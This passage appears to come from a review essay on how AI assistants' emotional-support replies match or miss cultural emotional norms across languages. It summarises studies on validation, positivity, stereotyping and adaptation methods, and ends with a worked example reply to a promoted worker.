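Havaldar and colleagues ran an early test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They wrote 19 questions about situations in which emotional norms differ, such as how you would feel if your parents moved in right after your wedding, or if guests kept their shoes on in your home. The models had to answer in one sentence, as if they were human. The researchers asked the questions both in English, with a prompt that named a country ("You live in China"), and in the local language, with no country named.

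Eight volunteers, two each for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant they would fully expect the answer from a native speaker. Answers in Chinese and Japanese, such as GPT-4's description of confronting a friend as "fun and exciting", scored lower than English answers with the country named. English speakers gave the highest ratings, which did not depend on the version.

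Havaldar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 responds in Japanese like "an American fluent in Japanese but unaware of Japanese culture or values". The ratings show that the answers were not what Japanese speakers expected, but the researchers did not ask Americans whether they would expect such answers from an American. The answers may not be typical of Americans either, since few Americans look forward to confronting a friend.

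The raters also gave a single score for whether both the wording and the content sounded like a native speaker, so a response could score low because its Chinese was clumsy or because it expressed feelings a Chinese speaker wouldn't. The two versions differed in language and in whether they named the country, so either difference could explain the drop. A third version, in Japanese with "You live in Japan" added, would have helped to show which.

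### English and Ukrainian replies to people in crisis

A newer study, *SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026), scored language separately. It tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 messages in both English and Ukrainian, after Chorna noticed that a support chatbot's replies differed between the two languages. GPT-4o wrote the messages, which were about stress, panic, loneliness, tension and being displaced within Ukraine.

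A native Ukrainian speaker with advanced English rated 300 of the 3,000 replies on a scale of 1 to 5 for empathy, naturalness and cultural grounding (how well the reply took account of the user's language and background). Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated all the replies. Each cell of the table shows the English average followed by the Ukrainian average.

| Model | Empathy, human rater | Naturalness, human rater | Cultural grounding, human rater | Cultural grounding, AI judges |
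|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.14, 3.56 | 3.44, 3.44 | 3.54, 3.74 | 2.77, 3.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.44, 2.72 | 3.56, 2.70 | 3.70, 2.50 | 2.60, 3.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.70, 2.58 | 3.92, 2.16 | 3.26, 2.16 | 2.74, 3.31 |

The human rater judged Gemini and Llama worse in Ukrainian on all three measures, but not DeepSeek. Each average of the rater's scores covers about 50 replies, so DeepSeek's small gains may be due to chance. The other models' losses are probably too large to be.

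Llama lost most on naturalness. Its Ukrainian was often stiff and academic and sometimes included untranslated phrases, so much of its problem was language. Gemini was fairly fluent and lost most on cultural grounding. Chorna describes its replies as structured, defensive reassurance full of clichés. That style might reflect a foreign norm, but it might equally be how assistants usually write, since it sounds canned in English too.

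These scores don't separate language from culture as well as the column headings suggest. One person gave all three scores, and the description of a 4 includes both natural idiom and local adaptation. A native speaker of Ukrainian may also notice awkward phrasing more easily in Ukrainian than in English.

The AI judges gave every model a higher score for cultural grounding in Ukrainian than in English. On the 300 replies that the human rater also scored, the judges' scores correlated with the rater's at 0.20 for empathy, 0.15 for naturalness and about −0.10 for cultural grounding, the last of which was not significantly different from zero. The judges may have given credit just for replying in Ukrainian. Some of the disagreement could reflect one rater's taste, but it is still a reason to be careful with other studies in which AI judges score replies in Korean or Japanese.

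### Fluent but foreign

A model can reply in perfect Korean and still say what an American would say. *Multilingual, Not Multicultural* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a birthday. An American might hope the person gets lots of gifts, while a Korean might ask whether they had seaweed soup that morning, a birthday tradition.

Lee and colleagues adapted 1,280 English conversations to Korean life and asked five models from 2024 or earlier to name the emotions in both versions. Average accuracy was 36.8 per cent on the English conversations and 32.7 per cent on the Korean ones. They also wrote 80 conversations about *jeong*, a bond that grows through shared experience, and *han*, a mixture of suffering, resilience and unfulfilled longing. The models recognised these emotions in at most 17.7 per cent of cases, even when the prompt explained them.

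EXAONE's scores suggest that weak Korean doesn't fully explain those results. The model, which the Korean company LG trained on a large amount of Korean text, named the right emotion in only 30 per cent of the adapted conversations, compared with 42 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet EXAONE's replies stood out for their cultural appropriateness. Recognising what a Korean person feels and answering as a Korean would may therefore be partly separate skills. However, GPT-4o scored the replies, and it may have given higher scores for better Korean.

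In *MATE* (2025), 29 young Koreans chatted with GPT-4o, and its main failures were a formulaic tone and generic validation. Both could come from Korean that reads like a translation, or from how the model writes in every language. The study had no English speakers for comparison, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers could separate the two problems by having an editor rewrite a model's Ukrainian replies in natural Ukrainian without changing what they say. In a hypothetical example, native speakers might give the original replies an average score of 2.5, the edited replies 3.3, and replies written by Ukrainians 3.9. Language would then account for 0.8 points of the gap and content for the other 0.6. To test whether the difference in content reflects an American norm, researchers could translate the model's replies into English and ask Americans whether they sound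 like something an American would write.

### Telling people that their feelings make sense

Emotional validation means telling someone that their feelings make sense, as in "It makes sense that you feel frustrated." It can help people in distress, but an assistant that validates everything sounds hollow. Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *I Understand How You Feel*, tested two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 8B, on when and how to validate. They used the same kinds of conversation in English and Japanese, some of them machine-translated.

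In the first task, models classified whether the next reply in a conversation should validate the user. The published precision and recall imply that Llama predicted validation in roughly 87 per cent of English cases and 95 per cent of Japanese ones, and GPT in roughly 63 and 74 per cent. Only about 36 per cent of cases were labelled as needing validation. Both models also predicted validation more often in Japanese than in English on a second set of conversations, originally spoken in Japanese.

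This looks like too much validation, especially in Japanese, but the labels are a strict standard because they record only whether the person in the original conversation validated the speaker. If that person asked a question instead, the label is "no", even if validation would have been welcome.

Pang and colleagues also asked native speakers about 200 cases, half of which were labelled "yes". Going by the published figures, the speakers said yes to about 63 per cent of the English cases and 71 per cent of the Japanese ones, so they too wanted more validation than the labels called for. Llama still answered yes in almost every case. GPT's rate of yes answers on these cases varied from about 45 per cent to more than 80, depending on whether the prompt included examples, so its usual rate is hard to determine.

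In the second task, the models wrote validating replies, and an AI judge scored them on several qualities, apparently out of 7. Without examples in the prompt, Llama scored 5.34 in English and 3.93 in Japanese for acknowledging feelings, while GPT scored 5.95 and 5.49. GPT's Japanese replies were as respectful as its English ones (both scored 6.94) but somewhat less explicit about what the user felt.

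A less explicit reply is not necessarily worse. Pang and colleagues mention that Japanese conversation is more indirect and relies on *aizuchi*, short sounds and words that show someone is listening. A reply that a Japanese user would like could lose points under a scoring guide that rewards naming the feeling. That would probably affect both models, though, so Llama's much larger drop suggests that weak Japanese was a big part of its problem.

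People also rated 100 replies, half in each language. For emotional understanding, they gave human-written replies an average of 5.92, GPT's 5.59 and Llama's 5.35. These averages combine both languages, so they can't show whether Japanese raters were stricter.

### Cheerfulness and reassurance

An assistant can accept a feeling and still try to make it go away. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), language models, mental health professionals and lay people replied to victims of verbal harassment. A word-counting program scored how positive the replies were on a scale up to 100, and the models averaged 77, the professionals 27 and the lay people 26. If the scores follow bell curves, a random model reply would be more positive than a random lay person's reply about nine times out of ten. The study did not compare languages, but such a large gap from both human groups is consistent with assistants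 having a way of responding that no culture shares.

Positive replies are sometimes appropriate, and people also play down each other's problems. *Incongruent Positivity* (2025) reports that people played down mild concerns in 57 per cent of replies, but severe ones, such as grief, in only 27 per cent. Models did the reverse, playing down mild concerns in 19 per cent of replies and severe ones in 33 per cent. They were also more likely than people to be dismissively positive about severe concerns (15.4 per cent against 7.0). The models' main fault here was being too positive about serious problems, rather than being too cheerful in general.

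*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) tracked the moods of simulated users over long conversations in English and Chinese. Most models kept users' moods higher in English, which the study interprets as better support. An assistant scores higher on the study's measures if it moves users quickly towards positive feelings, and the quickest way to do that was to distract them.

That standard is itself an emotional norm, and it poorly suits people who accept some bad feeling at an unpleasant moment, as the Hong Kong students in Sims and colleagues' follow-up did. Moods may have been lower in Chinese because the models were less skilled in Chinese, because they were less insistent on cheering people up, or because the simulated Chinese users were harder to cheer up.

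*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude's replies to one emotional-support prompt in six languages. All six had much the same structure: listen actively, don't minimise the problem, ask directly about self-harm and recommend professional help. They differed in the details. The German reply gave the number of a German crisis line, the Italian emphasised staying close and reasoning things through together, and the Spanish offered *acompañamiento*, or keeping someone company through a difficulty.

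The study treats the crisis line as a sign of Germans' trust in institutions. A single prompt is too little evidence for that, and a crisis line's number is useful in any culture. The results look more like one template with local vocabulary, though developers have the most reason to want the same reply everywhere when a message suggests possible self-harm.

For ordinary troubles, *What Users Cannot See* (2026) describes replies more usefully by separating soothing, reframing and endorsing. It analysed nearly 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. Endorsing mostly consisted of agreeing with the user's account of events and moral judgements, rather than using more emotional language.

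A soothing reply to the woman who got a promotion on the day her colleague got a warning might say that anyone would feel torn. A reframing reply might say that the warning has nothing to do with her, which invites her to drop the unease and keep the happiness. An endorsing reply might agree that she deserved the promotion more. None of the studies here measured whether an assistant presses people to resolve mixed feelings, or whether it does so equally in English and Japanese. Counting these behaviours in replies to her message in both languages would show this.

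### When the prompt names a culture

Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, gave four models the same 300 emotional experiences and varied the user's stated age, gender and culture. When "Confucian" culture was the only attribute stated, the models attributed weaker emotions to the user and showed less empathy than with any other single attribute. The study's human data did not support attributing so little anger to people from Confucian cultures.

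The replies also relied on stereotypes. Llama's most distinctive words included "filial" and "piety" in replies to Confucian users and "grog" in replies to English speakers. A model that mentions filial piety to someone who hasn't mentioned their parents has not learned a Confucian norm, and its reply may well fit that person worse than a generic one. All the experiences came from the same older survey of students that Turdubaeva and Lee used.

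For depression, assistants' replies can be tested against a clinical standard. Research has often found that Western patients emphasise psychological symptoms, such as sadness, while many East Asian patients emphasise bodily ones, such as tiredness or pain. In one study, 60 per cent of Malaysian Chinese patients came to doctors with bodily symptoms, compared with 13 per cent of white Australians. A common explanation is that bodily complaints are a safer way to ask for help where mental illness is heavily stigmatised.

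Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, asked five models, four of them small, which symptoms a depressed person from a given country would have. The models chose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14, so this was not free text. Sakai and colleagues measured cultural alignment as

A = P(bodily | Eastern) − P(bodily | Western)

where P is the share of chosen symptoms that were bodily. The Eastern personas were Japanese, Chinese and Indian, and the Western ones American, Canadian and Australian. If a model chose bodily symptoms 50 per cent of the time for the first group and 40 per cent for the second, A would be 0.10.

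With English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model and settings fitted the clinical pattern. When the models chose three or five symptoms, the magnitude of A was typically only 0.03 to 0.05, whether positive or negative. The models picked tiredness and depressed mood in about 60 per cent of possible cases, largely regardless of the country. They almost never picked suicidal thoughts in English, perhaps because of safety training.

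Writing the Eastern personas' prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi improved alignment in 15 of the 30 combinations, and the average change was not significant. A small DeepSeek model improved in every setting, while GPT-4o got worse in every setting. The change of language did affect the answers, widening the gap between Eastern and Western personas in 28 of the 30 combinations, but often not in the direction that clinical research predicts. The Western prompts stayed in English, so part of the gap may come from language rather than culture.

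When the prompt named no culture, the models' choices were no closer to those for Western personas than to those for Eastern ones. This is weak evidence against a Western default, because in English the choices for the two groups of personas were nearly the same.

Sakai and colleagues note that the clinical pattern also varies, depending partly on whether doctors use interviews or questionnaires. They suggest that chatbots could emphasise bodily symptoms for users from Eastern countries, but that would fail a Japanese user whose main symptom is hopelessness.

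### Who asks assistants for emotional support

In November 2025, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries about using AI chatbots for emotional support (*From Chatbots to Confidants*, 2026).

| Country | People surveyed | Users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 312 | 184 | 59% |
| Spain | 408 | 200 | 49% |
| United States | 585 | 184 | 31% |
| Italy | 678 | 198 | 29% |
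| Germany | 782 | 192 | 25% |
| Netherlands | 936 | 195 | 21% |
| France | 940 | 190 | 20% |

The number of users is close to 200 in every country, apparently because the researchers recruited until they had about that many. The shares therefore describe the online panel members who happened to answer, and the British figure of 59 per cent does not necessarily mean a majority of Britons.

About half of the users (49 per cent) wanted help with stress and anxiety, 41 per cent wanted to process their emotions, and 18 per cent wanted company when they were lonely. Many (45 per cent) were also just curious. They valued the low cost, support at any hour, and being able to express feelings without another person judging them. Emotional norms matter to that last benefit because a reply that treats a normal feeling as a problem is a kind of judgement.

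British and American users trusted the chatbots more, saw more benefits and were keener to use them than people in continental Europe. Country accounted for only about 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in these attitudes after adjustment for age, social status and other characteristics. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that English speakers may simply get better replies. The human scores for Gemini and Llama in Ukrainian make this plausible, but the survey did not test the replies.

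The survey covered six European languages and included nobody in Asia, Africa or Latin America. It therefore left out Japan, China and Korea, where research on human emotional norms gives the clearest reasons to expect a mismatch. Its Spanish speakers lived in Spain and poorly represent Spanish speakers elsewhere. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety benchmark for support chatbots, uses Mexican Spanish because crisis services, idioms and indirect ways of expressing distress in Mexico differ from their English-language equivalents.

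## Ways to adapt an assistant's emotional manner, and their risks

An assistant could respond to good news less enthusiastically, name feelings less often, or stop trying to cheer people up. Developers have little reason to change these behaviors unless matching the user's norms more closely makes a practical difference. The best evidence that it does comes from research on doctors, who also give advice in a particular emotional manner.

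### Does a matching manner matter?

Sims, Tsai and colleagues (2014), in *Choosing a Physician Depends on How You Want to Feel*, asked 185 American students to imagine that they needed a new doctor and to rate three with similar training. One wanted patients to lead "healthy, dynamic lifestyles", another promoted peace of mind and a calm life, and the third just offered medical care and information. Students rated how much they ideally wanted to feel excited on a five-point scale, and for each extra point, their willingness to choose the dynamic doctor rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. For each extra point in how much they ideally wanted to feel calm, their willingness to choose the doctor who promoted calm rose by 0.33 points. How excited or calm the students actually felt did not predict their choice of either doctor.

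Students also put more trust in the doctor who matched their ideals, and trust statistically accounted for most of both effects. But ratings of trust and choice were closely correlated (.70 for the dynamic doctor and .63 for the calm one), so they may have measured the same judgement.

These students only imagined a choice, but in *Patients Respond More Positively to Physicians Who Focus on Their Ideal Affect*, Sims and Tsai (2015) randomly assigned 101 adults to an excited or a calm doctor at what they presented as a virtual health centre. The doctor was an actor in short videos, which makes the set-up fairly similar to using an online assistant. Both versions included the same six recommendations, such as a brisk walk after dinner, but the excited doctor promised that people would feel energised and the calm doctor promised that they would feel rested.

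For the next five days, participants reported how much of the advice they had followed. The more they wanted to feel excited, the more of the excited doctor's advice they followed, and the same was true of calm and the calm doctor. Overall, neither doctor's advice was followed significantly more than the other's. But participants reported their behaviour and their wishes together the next morning, so having taken the walk might have led someone to remember wanting to feel energetic.

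The effect also varies with culture, according to *Asian Americans Respond Less Favorably to Excitement (vs. Calm)-Focused Physicians* (Sims, Koopmann-Holm and colleagues, 2017). In the first study, 198 adults rated how likely they were to choose each doctor. European Americans rated the excited doctor 1.07 points above the calm one, Chinese Americans 0.38 points and Hong Kong Chinese 0.06 points. Hong Kong Chinese therefore lacked European Americans' preference for excitement, but they did not prefer the calm doctor. The researchers proposed that cultural goals shape ideal affect, which then shapes the choice, but this path accounted for only about 4 per cent of the difference between the groups.

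In the second study, 81 students watched a doctor give nine health tips. European Americans later recalled an average of 6.6 tips from the excited doctor and 5.4 from the calm one. Asian Americans recalled 5.4 and 5.8 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. An adviser's manner may therefore affect how much of the advice people remember, as well as whether they like the adviser.

There is less evidence from chatbots. Petrova (2026), in *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use*, describes an experiment in which 394 Americans and 401 Chinese participants read conversations between ChatGPT and a person with mental health concerns. Emojis lowered the Americans' ratings of the information. When the person in the conversation had shared painful feelings, emojis also made Americans less willing to use the service. Chinese ratings hardly changed, but many were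 already at the top of the scale, which would hide an effect. The researchers translated the English replies into Chinese, so the experiment did not test a Chinese manner of replying.

Some people may want an assistant to show no emotion. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys about people's ideal future AI, in which European Americans were more likely than Chinese respondents to want AI with no emotion and little autonomy. Chinese respondents cared more about feeling connected to AI, and African Americans' answers resembled those of both groups. A flat, businesslike assistant is therefore not culturally neutral either.

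### What an assistant can go by

An assistant usually knows little about the user. It can rely on the prompt language, a country the user names, the user's own words, or the user's answer to a question, but each of these can mislead. For example, one hypothetical user grew up in São Paulo in a Japanese-speaking family and writes in Japanese. Another left Osaka for Toronto fifteen years ago and writes in English at work and in Japanese at home.

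| Cue | Raised in São Paulo | Moved from Osaka to Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | The assistant applies Japanese norms, though she learned many of hers from Brazilian friends | It switches norms between her office and her home, perhaps more than she does |
| Named country | "Brazil" leaves out her family, and "Japan" leaves out most of her life | "Japan" suggests norms she may have dropped, and "Canada" norms she may only partly share |
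| Her own words | They reveal what she chooses to say about this event, but not what she holds back | She may understate a feeling in Japanese that she would name in English |
| A question | She may not be able to say how she wants to feel | Her answer may be out of date in a few years |

Prompt language is the easiest cue to use, and it carries some information. The diary study of East Asian Canadians found that their feelings followed a different pattern after they had spoken an Asian language, so the woman in Toronto may really change somewhat between office and home. But people from one background differ in how far their norms have shifted, and an assistant cannot infer this from the language they use. Among the Chinese Americans in the 2017 research, those who identified more with Chinese than with American culture had a weaker preference for the excited doctor. A model may also be less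 accurate about a culture's emotional norms when prompted in that culture's language. Bhattacharyya's and Dai's teams found that English prompts did better.

Developers might instead keep the model working in English and tell it whose norms to follow. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested a version of this approach on eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, using 600 questions from a web forum about everyday interpersonal problems. For each of twelve languages, they had a model write advice in that language, translated it into English, and compared it with advice the model wrote in English as a "native speaker".

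With the English persona, models used more words expressing friendliness and support, but another model judged their advice less concrete and less attentive to other people's feelings. One user complained that her boyfriend answered every criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested she tell him, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". When it wrote in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested warning him that if he couldn't listen, "we're not solving anything". The models also chose confrontation more often with the persona when they had to pick a course of action. Won and Hu did not ask native speakers which advice they would give, so the results show that the two methods differ but don't establish which is better.

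The user's own words are a more specific guide than their language or country, but people don't always say what they feel. In *AI as Relational Translator*, Xiao and Calvo (2026) discuss migrants from East Asia who say "I'm fine", or *daijobu* in Japanese. They propose that an assistant should not take the phrase as proof that nothing is wrong, but should not assume hidden distress either, since people sometimes leave things vague to protect themselves or a relationship.

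Asking users how they want to feel may not reveal which emotional manner they prefer. The third study in the 2017 research used the same 101 adults as Sims and Tsai's experiment. Asian Americans rated the calm doctor above the excited one (5.47 against 5.01 out of 7), while European Americans rated the excited doctor higher (5.35 against 4.91). But the two groups had given almost identical answers about how excited and calm they wanted to feel, so an assistant that relied on those answers would have treated them alike.

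The answers still predicted which advice individuals said they had followed, but they didn't capture something that differed between the groups. Sims and colleagues suggest that people may hold some ideals they can't easily report.

### Training a model on local norms

Reading the cues correctly only helps if the model knows the norms they point to. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models more about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. They collected 3,490 questions and had native speakers rate models' answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. Then they trained four small models from 2023 and 2024 to prefer the highest-rated answer to each question over the lowest-rated one. The table shows scores on 150 new questions per culture, before and after training. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores correlated closely with native speakers' (r = .93).

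| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average score rose, but mostly by less than half a point, and the gains were generally smallest in Japanese. Training on preferences seems to help a model use existing knowledge more than it adds cultural knowledge. Further training on Japanese text and instructions had a much larger effect, raising Llama's Japanese score from 2.63 to 5.69. Training on native speakers' preferences then added 0.32. On the questions about social norms, the text and instructions added 3.00 points and the preferences added 0.13. With only 30 such questions, the gain of 0.13 could easily be chance.

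*CARE* covers cultural entities, opinions, social norms, everyday knowledge, and language and proverbs, but it doesn't test emotional manner. A model could learn which gifts are suitable at a Japanese wedding and still tell a grieving user to look on the bright side. Only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers provided the main ratings. International students wrote the new questions about social norms and looked for ideas in posts about culture shock. People who live abroad notice norms that others take for granted, but their own norms may have shifted.

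Another approach leaves the assistant unchanged and has a separate model write down the relevant norm before the assistant replies. In *NORMCRAFT* (2026), this method scored 18.0 percentage points higher on coverage of the relevant norms than training the assistant, and 14.1 points higher on faithfulness to them. A person can also read the written norm and reject it. The risk is that the norm may be wrong. On a different test, training raised a small norm-writing model's coverage from 27.6 to 76.9, but its faithfulness reached only 25.3.

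Methods aimed at emotion itself are rarer. Pang and colleagues, whose tests found that models validate feelings too often, also built a small program to decide when a reply should validate them. It combines a general language model with emotion recognisers for English and Japanese. In 51 per cent of the moments it picked, the listener in the original conversation had validated the speaker, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-4.1 nano and 38 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning Llama on the task did not improve its figure.

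By those results, the program would validate in about 47 per cent of cases, which is much closer to the 36 per cent in the labels than either chatbot's rate. But some of the Japanese conversations were machine translations from English, so the program may have learned when English speakers validate each other and may apply the same timing in Japanese.

*ArtECulture* (2026) comes closer to training on cultural differences in feeling. It fine-tunes models on artworks, each paired with an emotion reported by people from a given culture and an explanation of that emotion. With English prompts, Qwen3.6 27B matched the English label 58 per cent of the time, the Chinese label 50 per cent and the Arabic label 38 per cent. Even a model that did well on all three might not predict how people in those cultures feel about events in their own lives, such as a promotion.

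Developers could also adjust tone directly. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, stronger steering of Gemma 2's internal features generally made the target emotion more prominent in its writing. Developers would still have to decide how prominent the emotion should be.

### How assistants change what users write and feel

A mismatch between an assistant's emotional norms and a user's may shrink because the user adapts to the assistant. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) tested whether AI changes how people write. Its 118 Indian and American participants wrote about cultural topics with or without AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions moved Indians' writing towards Western styles and saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians. These findings concern style and productivity, so they can't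 show whether suggestions also change the feelings people describe. If they do, the altered text could enter the training data of later models and strengthen the same emotional norms.

*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) measured emotion in real conversations between users and chatbots. The chatbots expressed somewhat more optimism and joy than the users did. The emotions in a chatbot's messages and its user's messages also changed in more similar ways than in randomly matched pairs. The study concludes that the two adapt to each other, but some of the similarity would arise anyway because both are discussing the same events. The study also doesn't show that the chatbots changed how anyone felt after the conversation.

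Advice could have a more direct effect. If a user confronts a friend because the assistant suggested it, the assistant's norm has affected their relationship, even if the user's beliefs about emotion stay the same.

### Which norm should an assistant follow?

The doctor studies give a practical reason to follow local norms, since people may remember and follow advice better when its manner suits them. Fairness is another reason. If developers do nothing, users everywhere get whatever manner training produced, and those whose norms differ most from it have to adjust the most.

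A local norm is only an average, so an assistant that treated everyone as typical would often be wrong. It could also slide into stereotype, as Llama did when it brought up filial piety with users described as Confucian. Defenders of local norms can reply that every default is wrong for somebody and a local one is wrong for fewer people, which is a good argument if the model has learned the local norm. Even models with broad knowledge of Japan may not have learned its emotional norms. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged above 8 out of 10 on the questions about Japanese culture that Guo and colleagues collected, but GPT-4o matched native speakers' labels for only 43 per cent of CEDAR's Japanese text scenes.

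Some norms can also do harm. Xiao and Calvo describe how concern for "face", or social standing, can lead people to hide distress because it might shame them or burden others. An assistant that fully adopted this norm would drop the subject when a user who hadn't slept for weeks said everything was fine. Ignoring the norm is also risky because a blunt remark about depression might embarrass the user into ending the conversation.

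Xiao and Calvo's design puts safety ahead of cultural fit but still lets an assistant be indirect. For example, the assistant could ask about sleep and work, and mention that a doctor can help with both, without making users say how they feel. That way, the assistant can respect how people talk about distress without endorsing the idea that they should keep it to themselves.

The case for one consistent character is that people should know what they are dealing with. If a bilingual user describes the same quarrel in two languages, the assistant should not advise her to confront her boyfriend in one conversation and to let it go in the other. Developers can also test a single manner more thoroughly than fifty. But a single manner always suits some groups better than others, and assistants' current manner seems more positive than that of people in general. Supporters can reply that consistency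 need not extend to tone. A good doctor is equally honest with every patient but doesn't speak to them all in the same way. This version of the argument is convincing for honesty and safety, but it doesn't settle questions of tone, such as how excited an assistant should sound about a promotion.

Adapting to the individual user avoids many of these problems. It suits migrants, whose norms change, and anyone who differs from their group's average. It also fits affect valuation theory, which emphasizes how a particular person wants to feel. But the assistant would have to learn and remember personal information, and people can't always say how they want to feel.

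Giving people the manner they want may not be good for them either. If someone wants to feel only happy about her promotion, the assistant would help her dismiss guilt that might have made her kinder to her colleague. But an assistant can be as quiet or cheerful as the user likes without agreeing with everything she thinks, and it can still mention the colleague.

On the evidence so far, the individual is a better guide than culture, which is useful mainly for suggesting what else a message might mean. Xiao and Calvo propose treating cultural readings as guesses for the user to confirm or correct, but their paper does not test this design on users. They also point out that people might feel better simply because an assistant was warm. A fair test would therefore compare a culturally adapted assistant with an equally warm one that is not adapted.

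### A reply to the promoted worker

The office worker mentioned her promotion and her colleague's warning without saying how she felt about either. An assistant that tells her she earned the promotion and that the warning is not her fault assumes she needs permission to be happy. If it tells her the situation must be awkward, it assumes she is uneasy.

An assistant could write instead: "Congratulations on the promotion! And your colleague's warning came the same afternoon. How has the day been for you? If it would help, we could work out how to tell people your news or what to say to your colleague."

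Congratulating her assumes that the promotion is good news, which is a fairly safe guess in either culture. The second sentence repeats a fact she chose to include, without attaching a feeling to it. Leaving out the warning would suggest that it has nothing to do with her happiness. The reply uses "and" because "but" would make the warning seem to spoil the good news. It also avoids saying that the assistant is thrilled for her, a claim some users would find odd.

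Her answer then matters more than the language she uses. If she wants to celebrate, the assistant can help her plan a dinner. If she says she is happy but feels terrible for her colleague, it can accept both feelings without trying to talk her out of either. If she says only that she's fine, it can help with whatever practical task she chooses and not bring up her feelings.

Even this reply follows a norm, because asking about someone's day invites them to talk about themselves, and some people would find that intrusive. The reply therefore also offers practical help. By asking what to say to her colleague, she can show that the warning is on her mind without having to describe what she feels.
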